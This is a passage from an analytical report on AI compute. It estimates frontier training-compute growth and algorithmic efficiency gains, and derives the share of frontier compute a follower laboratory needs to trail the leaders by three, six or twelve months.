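A laboratory whose fleet grows faster than the world's stock of chips holds a larger share of that stock every year. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's rough estimate of the chips then in operation.

| Laboratory | Fleet (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of world stock |
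|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five together had about 38 percent. The rest went to such things as recommender systems, smaller developers and models for images or biology.

If a group of laboratories has a share s of the stock, and its fleet grows by a factor g_lab each year while the stock grows by g_world, the group would own the whole stock after ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g_lab/g_world) years. Epoch AI works through a case in which the top two laboratories start with 20 percent and grow 4× a year while the world stock grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the world stock grew 2.5× a year instead, they would reach 100 percent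 in 3.4 years. If all five laboratories in the table grew 4× a year, they would own all the chips in just over two years, around the start of 2028.

They would have to slow down before that, because the other users will not give up all their chips. Supply could also grow faster, but Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4× growth from then on would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year. It considers that feasible only if AI sharply accelerates economic growth. So 4× is plausible for two or three more years, and after that g should move towards the growth rate of supply.

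Single sites show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that one site would be able to do more than 225 of these runs a month by the end of 2027, which also implies about 3.3× a year. The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. That would mean growth of only 2.2× a year, though a site that nobody has announced yet could overtake Hyperion. A laboratory that wants its training compute to grow faster than single sites do has to spread a run over several of them, which is less efficient.

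### The limit on run length

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Training time can't keep growing for much longer, because extending a run beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer commits to its chips and methods when a run begins. Suppose a laboratory wants to finish on a given date and starts L years earlier. A longer run has more time to compute, so its output rises in proportion to L. But an earlier start also means older chips and older methods. If methods improve by a factor a each year and chips by a factor h, the effective compute of the finished run is proportional to

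L × (a × h)^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(a × h). Epoch AI uses a = 3 and h = 1.35, which gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. It puts the limit between 6 and 14 months after allowing for uncertainty in both rates. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress in methods shortens the limit on how long a training run should last. With a = 10, Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the best length is 4.6 months, so Astra's six months of pre-training would have been too long. The real limit may be longer, however, because the model assumes smooth progress and no improvements once a run is under way. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main calculation because laboratories can add new chips in the middle of a run.

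Once runs stop getting longer, a trend of 5× a year falls to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6×, unless laboratories add computing power faster than before. They have room to give a single run a larger share of their chips. The 250,000 H100-equivalents behind Astra were about 14 percent of OpenAI's fleet when the run began. If runs kept growing 5× a year at a fixed length while the fleet grew 4×, that share would rise by a quarter each year and take nearly six years to reach half. World supply and the size of single sites are therefore likely to limit growth well before OpenAI runs short of chips in its own fleet.

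### Values for the calculation

The central value is g = 4. It matches the recent growth of OpenAI's fleet and is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for single runs. It is also close to the 3.7× a year from GPT-3 to Astra and the 3.6× a year that remains if runs stop getting longer. Planned hardware also supports this value. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, four times as many as OpenAI used for Astra. If a run on all of them takes as long as Astra's and finishes about a year after it, training compute will have grown fourfold in that time.

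The high value is g = 5, which assumes the trend since 2020 continues. Laboratories would have to make up for the limit on run length by using more of their fleets for each run and by linking sites together. Epoch AI's interval extends to 6×, but without longer runs, 6× a year would be nearly twice the growth of the largest sites.

The low value is g = 2.5, the growth of chip supply. It is too low for 2027 if the leaders keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, but it is the most likely of the three from about 2028, when that share can't rise much further. A figure below 2.5 would require growth in chip sales to slow again or the leaders to lose share to other buyers. A slowdown would also change what a follower has to spend, since its target would rise more slowly.

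The largest training run would grow from 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026 to 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2028 at the low growth rate, 1.9 × 10²⁸ at the central rate and 3 × 10²⁸ at the high rate.

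## Estimating how fast the compute for a given capability falls

Outsiders can check compute growth against chip sales and power use, but nobody can observe the efficiency gain (a) directly. Researchers infer it from the improvement in models that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Any errors in the compute estimates and test scores therefore end up in the estimate of the efficiency gain.

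Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. In a February 2026 survey, Epoch AI found error bars ranging from 1.1× to 300× a year. As of November 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer figure for the annual rate.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Suppose a leading laboratory reaches some level of capability with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level then falls over time. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods let a laboratory go beyond that level with another run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

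The two rates would be equal if every new method saved the same proportion of compute at every capability level. In practice, catch-up is probably faster, because repeating a result is easier than getting it for the first time. The follower knows the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader got it. It may also use distillation, which, as Epoch AI notes, reduces the compute needed for capabilities that some model already has but does not enable higher ones.

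A follower needs the catch-up rate. The frontier rate matters more for forecasting when AI will reach capabilities that no model yet has.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a set score

The more direct way to estimate a starts with a fixed score on a test. A researcher lists every model that has reached the score, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only the models that used less compute than any before them. The researcher then plots the logarithm of compute against the date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a. If only two models remain, the calculation is

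a = (C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/t)

where C₁ and C₂ are the training compute of the earlier and the later model, and t is the time between them in years.

In an early example from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown retrained published classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7× a year (described in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*).

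Results for language models are higher and much more scattered. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried the method as a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose approach underlies the ECI. Their central estimate was about 10× a year, from individual results between 2× and 400×. Aaron Scher repeated the calculation in a 2025 analysis that Epoch AI includes in its survey. He used a dozen levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and models from March 2023 to September 2025. The median was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Scher himself expected 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

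Two models from the summer of 2025 show why the results vary so much. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two perform similarly, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth as much training compute. With C₁ ÷ C₂ = 5 and t = 1/12, the formula gives a = 5¹², or a factor of about 244 million a year.

OpenAI had got more out of a smaller run than xAI had got out of a very large one. The formula treats this difference between two laboratories as a change over time and raises it to the twelfth power, which produces the 244-million-fold figure. Methods did not improve at that pace, even for a month. Measurement errors grow in the same way. If two models a month apart used the same compute, but the estimate for the earlier one is 20 percent too high, the formula gives a ninefold annual gain (1.2¹² = 8.9).

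Estimates that use more models can still be unreliable. At one level of the index in Scher's data, the fitted line fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, based on only seven months of releases. The median is therefore a better guide than the average, and a slope that covers less than a year is weak evidence.

The Grok 4 case also matters in practice, because a laboratory can soon match a model with far less compute only if the original model used compute wastefully. A follower has to match whichever laboratory reached the frontier first, and it can't count on that laboratory having been wasteful.

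### Fitting compute, date and performance together

The alternative is a statistical model that uses all the data at once, including models that set no record. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as developers make the model larger and give it more data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

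L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers represented progress by replacing N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the date. A later model is therefore treated as if it had more parameters and more training data. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rates of the two effective values add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

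"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicts models left out of the fit. In the chosen version, the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, so it falls roughly 3× a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a fall of between 5.3× and 1.8× a year. With updated data, Epoch AI puts the interval for the yearly fall at 1.5× to 64×.

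This 3× is best treated as a historical estimate, because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. The formula also relies on the false assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

For their 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues replaced prediction error with a capability score built from 38 benchmarks. They relate the score C to training compute F by

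C = k ln F + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. Finding a takes two steps. Within a family of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe, b is constant, so the differences in score reveal k. Three Llama families gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for every other model, and they found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The efficiency gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

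The estimate depends mostly on k, which is based on twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and a gain of 20× a year, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Other choices also change the estimate. Including distilled models lowers it to 5×, and following the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores raises it to 9×. A simple regression gives 20×, with a 95 percent interval from 7× to 40×.

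The same numbers constrain the product of a and g more tightly than either rate alone. The frontier's score rose by 0.55 a year, which at k = 0.168 is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 26 each year (e^(0.55/0.168)). If training compute grew 4.4× a year, methods account for the other 6×. If it grew only 1.6× a year, as it did for most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, methods account for about 16×. Assuming low values for both rates therefore means assuming that the frontier will advance more slowly than it has so far.

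That could happen if compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the link. It assumes that better methods come mainly from experiments, so ln a is proportional to the growth rate of the compute spent on experiments. If that growth slowed from 4× a year to 2×, an efficiency gain of 10× would fall to about 3.2×. The model doesn't include research labour as a bottleneck, so it also leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up progress.

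Whitfill and colleagues also estimate a from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. They measured how time horizons rise with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. They estimate a at about 3.5× a year. Epoch AI lists their result as 3×, with a 95 percent interval from 2× to 40×.

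### Evidence from falling prices

People also often cite Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in support of 3× a year. In *The Price of Progress*, they recorded what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition between hosting companies keeps margins low, and then divided the price decline by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3× a year.

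But this is the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one can fall at a different rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the price decline mostly comes from small models distilled from ever-better large ones. So the agreement with the 3× from 2024 is probably a coincidence.

On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of using models that score in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest range. If training compute follows the same pattern, the savings would be largest soon after the frontier reaches a capability, which is when a follower with a short lag needs them.

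The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Annual gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6× | 1×–50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with similar scores | Least compute | 10× | 2×–400× |
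| Scher, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute | 16× (median) | 2×–200× (80%, around an expectation of 20×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons | Statistical model | 3×–3.5× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of running benchmarks | Price trend | 3× (use, not training) | |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The literature as a whole | Judgement | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

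The statistical models all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained language models of up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Most innovations, such as newer activation functions and optimisers, each cut compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including a new architecture, cut compute by a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

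The new architecture, the Transformer, was the exception. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one token after another, but nearly all current ones are Transformers, which process many tokens at once. In the experiments, the avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for Transformers. Ten times more compute therefore removes 14 percent of an LSTM's avoidable error and 19 percent of a Transformer's. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by about 2.4.

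A correction from 2022 works in a similar way. Developers had been following a rule that made their models too large for the amount of training data. This mistake wastes little compute in small runs, but the waste grows with the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, or about 2.1× a year, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3× a year. The paper's first version, which Epoch AI discusses, gave a gain of 2.23× a year at 10²³ FLOP.

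The large-scale figures are uncertain because the LSTM runs all stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers extrapolated the trend over five orders of magnitude, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check it. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The annual rate varies much less, from 1.8× to 2.6×. The study also leaves out post-training and all developments since 2023.

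Other work supports this. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how a University of Chicago team tested several innovations on a scaled-down GPT-2. Together, the innovations that help at any size cut compute by a factor of 3.5. Those that need a large training run, above all the Transformer, can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another example of these, the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted its advantage as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

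### What a smaller run can expect

A laboratory whose training runs stay the same size gains less from new methods than the frontier does. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months (1.9× a year), compared with every 7 months (3.3× a year) for a developer whose runs grew along with everyone else's.

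Scale-dependence matters much less to a follower only a few months behind. With a = 3, matching the frontier of a year ago takes a third of the compute the leader used, and with a = 10 it takes a tenth. Runs of that size are large enough to benefit from nearly everything the leader does. Scale-dependence would be a serious handicap for a laboratory that planned to stay three years behind, because with a = 10 its runs would be a thousand times smaller than those it was trying to match.

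It also casts doubt on the estimates. If the leaders discovered nothing new and only trained larger Transformers every year, the Transformers' advantage over the LSTMs of 2012 would still grow, and a statistical model fitted to the whole period would count that growth as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same sequence of growing models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers.

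A follower's savings should be measured against the method the leader used some months ago. If the leader was already using Transformers then, the follower saves no compute by using them now. Rates measured from 2012 may therefore be too high for a follower. Comparing recent models that reach the same score avoids this problem, so the results of the least-compute method deserve some weight despite their scatter.

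We don't know how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. If this were nearly true, followers could save very little compute by waiting, which is hard to reconcile with how little compute some of them have needed to match older models.

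### The share that comes from better data

Better algorithms alone can hardly explain an efficiency gain of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this implausible, given how similar their designs are. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* attributes most of what is usually counted as algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now they use heavily filtered and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they want a model to do well.

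Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They took one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and making the same change to the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the two separate factors would give.

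Patel and Han warn that the balance may be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully selected text. Large models can also absorb mediocre text, and developers who filter too strictly run out of text and have to repeat it. Many improvements to model design are meant to keep very large training runs stable, so they show little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

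Karpathy's nanochat is another small-scale example. Anyone can train it for about $73, and it matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at the sources of this 600-fold fall: 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from technical optimisation. Only the data and the algorithms clearly reduce the number of FLOP. Together they give a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year, which is close to Patel and Han's figure.

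A follower can download the public datasets, but the leaders also spend billions of dollars a year on data and practice tasks that they don't release. To get the full efficiency gain, a follower has to buy or produce comparable data and tasks, which will use up some of the money it saves on compute.

### The gap in post-training

Laboratories publish very little about how much compute post-training takes, and Epoch AI's survey contains only three figures for efficiency gains in post-training. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3× a year without explaining it. The other two figures are for one-off gains, usually 5× to 30× for an individual technique and 10× for the first reasoning models. No one knows how often developers will find more gains like these.

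The gap can make estimates of a too low or too high. Estimates based on pre-training error are too low because they miss the gains from post-training. Estimates based on benchmark scores include these gains but often leave out the compute used to achieve them. This makes a recent model appear to have needed less compute than it did, so the estimate of a is too high. Tuning models to benchmarks also raises the estimate.

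Reasoning models complicate the meaning of *a* as well as its measurement. A follower that uses a reasoning model to match an older model needs less compute for training but more for running the model, and *a* includes only training compute.

### Values for the calculation

The two main values are a = 3 and a = 10. The value of 3 fits the estimates from pre-training and time horizons, and allows for followers that get new methods late. The value of 10 is Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training. It also matches Ho and colleagues' central result from the least-compute method, the closest available approach to measuring catch-up directly. Ho and colleagues' main estimate of 6× lies between the two values.

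A rate of 10 probably better describes how fast the best-equipped laboratories can reproduce a recent result, but 3 is the safer planning value for a new public laboratory. If the laboratory plans on 3 and the true rate is higher, it will have compute to spare, but if it plans on 10 and achieves 3, it will miss its target.

The outer cases are a = 2 and a = 50, the ends of Epoch AI's 80 percent interval. A value of 2 is close to the 2.1× from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and would become more likely if compute growth slowed and research progress slowed as a result. A value of 50 is close to Scher's weighted average, but a follower could sustain it only if the leader used compute wastefully or the follower got a great deal of help from stronger models. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 12 months at a = 2, 7.6 months at a = 3, 3.6 months at a = 10 and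 2.1 months at a = 50.

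## Calculating the compute for a lag of three, six or twelve months

Suppose a follower wants to match GPT-6 Astra in September 2027, a year after OpenAI released it. Astra took about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If methods improve threefold during that year (a = 3), the follower needs a third as much, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year (g = 5), the largest run of September 2027 will take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The follower's run will be a fifteenth of that size, or about 7 percent.

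### The formula

The same two steps work for any lag. If the frontier's largest run takes C FLOP today, the largest run τ years ago took C ÷ g^τ. Better methods have since divided the compute needed for that capability by a^τ. The follower therefore needs C ÷ (g^τ × a^τ). Dividing this by the frontier's C gives the compute fraction:

compute fraction = (g × a)^(−τ)

The same result follows from effective compute, which grows at the frontier by a factor of g × a each year, so it is now (g × a)^τ times the level the follower has to reach. Both laboratories use today's methods, so their FLOP differ by the same factor.

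The formula covers only the final training run, and τ is the time between the two laboratories' training completion dates. A lag measured between release dates has to be converted to a lag between completion dates first. With g = 4 and a = 3, a follower that releases nine months after the leader but finishes training twelve months after it needs 8 percent of the frontier's compute. Using the nine-month release lag would give 16 percent.

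### The compute fraction at each lag

With g = 5, the trend since 2020, and a = 3, the follower needs about 51 percent of the frontier's compute for a lag of three months, 26 percent for six and 7 percent for twelve. With a = 10, it needs about 38, 14 and 2 percent for the same lags. The table also shows results for the lower values of g and the outer values of a.

| g | a | g × a | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
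|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 60% | 37% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 50 | 125 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| **4** | **3** | **12** | **54%** | **29%** | **8%** |
| **4** | **10** | **40** | **40%** | **16%** | **2.5%** |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 51% | 26% | 7% |
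| 5 | 10 | 50 | 38% | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

The fraction depends only on the product of g and a. The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues implies that effective compute grows 26-fold a year, which would give fractions of 44, 20 and 4 percent for lags of three, six and twelve months, between the two bold rows. The 26-fold estimate depends on how much capability improves with extra compute. The Llama families at the two extremes give products of 16 and 98, or fractions of 25 and 10 percent for a six-month lag. The estimate also describes progress at the frontier, so a follower that catches up faster than the frontier advances would need less compute.

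The efficiency gain, a, affects the fraction more than g does at every lag. Raising a from 2 to 50 divides the fraction by 2.2 at three months, 5 at six and 25 at twelve, while raising g from 2.5 to 5 divides it by 1.2, 1.4 and 2. Converting the fraction to FLOP also requires the size of the frontier run, and the estimate for Astra ranges from 0.6 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 3.3 at every lag. Run size is the largest of the three uncertainties at three months, but the efficiency gain is the largest at six and twelve.

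If the target model already exists, compute growth has no effect on the FLOP the follower needs. Matching Astra in September 2027 takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a = 3, however large the leaders' runs have become by then. A funder needs g only when the target is a model that nobody has trained yet.

How the funder measures the lag can matter as much as either rate. With g = 4 and a = 3, each additional month of lag cuts the fraction of frontier compute needed by 19 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind the frontier in its developer's tests, which corresponds to 66 percent of frontier compute, but eight months behind in the US government's tests, which corresponds to 19 percent.

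### From a compute budget to a lag

A laboratory that already knows what share of the frontier's compute it can afford needs the formula the other way round. If the share is f, the lag in years is

τ = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g × a)

With g = 5, a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute is about 10 months behind at a = 3 and 7 months behind at a = 10. With g = 4, the lags are 11 and 7.5 months. Each halving of the laboratory's share adds about three months to the lag at a = 3 and two at a = 10. These lags are roughly the right size, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months.

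A developer's lag stays constant as long as its share of the leaders' compute does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute and notes that if both sides gain equally from a new technique, the gap remains tenfold.

The follower in the formula can stay a fixed number of months behind because it uses methods that others discover. A laboratory that lost nine tenths of its compute and had to rely on its own research would have less compute for experiments, so its methods would improve more slowly too. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that its progress would be about six times slower than if its compute had stayed constant, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If a rival continued at the old speed, the laboratory would fall about another ten months behind every year.

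According to the same article, a developer's total compute to date shouldn't be multiplied by today's efficiency, because a new method improves only the training done after its discovery. This objection doesn't apply to a follower that trains each model from scratch with current methods, but one that keeps updating an old model can't count its earlier FLOP at today's efficiency.

The formula is exact only if all laboratories use the same methods, those methods save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, both rates are constant, and a single number can measure capability. None of these conditions is quite met. The examples below use the central value, g = 4.

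### When the follower has worse methods

Pilz and colleagues observed that by 2023 the leaders' unpublished methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. A follower may therefore learn of an improvement months after the leader starts using it.

If methods reach the follower d years late, the follower gets only τ − d years of efficiency gain, and the fraction becomes g^(−τ) × a^(−(τ − d)). With g = 4 and a = 10, a three-month delay raises the fraction for a six-month lag from 16 to 28 percent. If the delay is as long as the lag, the follower gains nothing from better methods and needs as much compute as the leader originally used. With g = 4, that is 71 percent of the frontier's current compute for a three-month lag, 50 percent for six months and 25 percent for twelve.

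Three months is probably too short a lag for a follower that learns from finished models. Epoch AI points out that even if the follower understood a new model's methods on release day, it would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. Working out those methods would take more time. A small academic team, for example, took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. To stay three months behind, a follower has to develop most of the methods at the same time as the leaders.

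The follower may also be less skilled. If its methods need twice as much compute as the leaders' for the same result, every fraction in the table doubles. With a = 3, a three-month lag would then take 107 percent of the frontier's compute, more than the leaders themselves use. With any given amount of compute, the follower would be 3.3 months further behind than if it were equally skilled.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that estimates of a are also distorted by differences in how much data laboratories choose to use. A laboratory with good algorithms might use less data because it can win with less, or more data because laboratories that are skilled with algorithms also tend to be skilled with data. In a simulation where true progress was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 93 percent under the first pattern and 16.5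 percent under the second.

If efficiency is growing nine times more slowly than the 2024 estimate, as Whitfill thinks possible, the gain is 1.13× a year rather than 3×. The fractions for lags of three, six and twelve months would then be 69, 47 and 22 percent, almost as high as with no efficiency gain. The ninefold figure is a rough first estimate, but it is a reason not to treat a = 3 as a worst case.

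### When a smaller run gains less

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from a new method as a function of the size of the run, not as a fixed number. To put this into the formula, let φ be the compute fraction, and suppose that a run as large as the frontier's gets the full gain of a^τ. A smaller run gets a^τ × φ^s, where s measures how strongly the gain depends on size. The follower's compute multiplied by its gain has to equal the compute the frontier used τ years ago, so

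φ × a^τ × φ^s = g^(−τ), which gives φ = (g × a)^(−τ/(1 + s))

With s = 0, this is the original formula. The best-studied scale-dependent change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, suggests an s of about 0.4. Epoch AI reports that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which implies an s of 0.42. Forethought gives total gains for 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold at the growing frontier and 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, which implies 0.43 if the frontier ended near 10²³ FLOP. Both sets of figures come from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

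| Lag | a = 3, s = 0 | a = 3, s = 0.4 | a = 10, s = 0 | a = 10, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| 6 months | 29% | 41% | 16% | 27% |
| 12 months | 8% | 17% | 2.5% | 7% |

The correction grows with the lag. At twelve months it doubles the compute if a = 3 and nearly triples it if a = 10.

This is a severe case, because it assumes that everything laboratories discover during the lag depends on scale as much as the Transformer did. If s were 0.04, the fraction for twelve months at a = 3 would rise only from 8.3 to 9.2 percent. Nobody knows the right value of s for recent methods. Ho and colleagues wanted to test for scale-dependence in their benchmark data but had too few models of different sizes.

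The upper limit comes from the extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where compute is the bottleneck. A follower then gains nothing from better methods and needs the same 71, 50 and 25 percent as one without access to them. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found methods for large runs because they were planning large runs. A follower could look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

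### When growth is uneven

The size of the frontier's largest run increases in jumps. A follower that wants to match Astra after six months, in March 2027, needs 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a = 3. The formula divides this by a trend value of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives 29 percent. But if the next run larger than Astra came exactly a year after it, Astra would still be the largest finished run in March, and the follower would need 58 percent of its compute. The number of FLOP is the same in both comparisons, so it is a better basis for a contract than the percentage.

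Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to complete. A developer can rent a small number of chips immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. If g changes during the lag, the calculation should replace g^τ with the actual ratio of the frontier's compute now to its compute at the start of the lag. For example, if g fell from 4 to 2.5 halfway through a twelve-month lag, frontier compute would grow 3.2-fold over the year, and the fraction at a = 3 would be 10.5 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

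Uneven progress in methods is a bigger problem for short lags. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Suppose a tenfold annual gain consists of steady threefold progress and one sudden 3.3-fold improvement. A follower with a six-month lag needs 9 percent of frontier compute if the sudden improvement comes in time for its run, and 29 percent if it doesn't. The smooth formula gives 16 percent, which is too little in the second case. A laboratory that has to meet its target every time should therefore plan using only the steady part of the gain.

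### When capabilities advance at different rates

The formula treats the frontier as a single level that one model reaches on one date. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score, 166, and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. A follower that matched Astra six months later could therefore be more than six months behind the best model for software engineering.

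The efficiency gain can also differ between fields. A follower with 29 percent of the frontier's compute is six months behind if a = 3, but it would be four months behind in a field where a = 10 and just over seven in one where a = 2. A funder that cares mainly about one field should use that field's efficiency gain if it has been measured, and otherwise allow a margin in its compute estimate.

### The price of each month

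At a lag of zero, the formula gives 100 percent of the frontier's compute. Each month cut from the lag takes more compute than the one before. With g = 4 and a = 3, reducing the lag from twelve months to eleven takes an extra 2 percentage points of frontier compute, going from three months to two takes 12, and eliminating the last month takes 19. With g = 4, the frontier run of September 2027 would use 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so one percentage point would be more than twice the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

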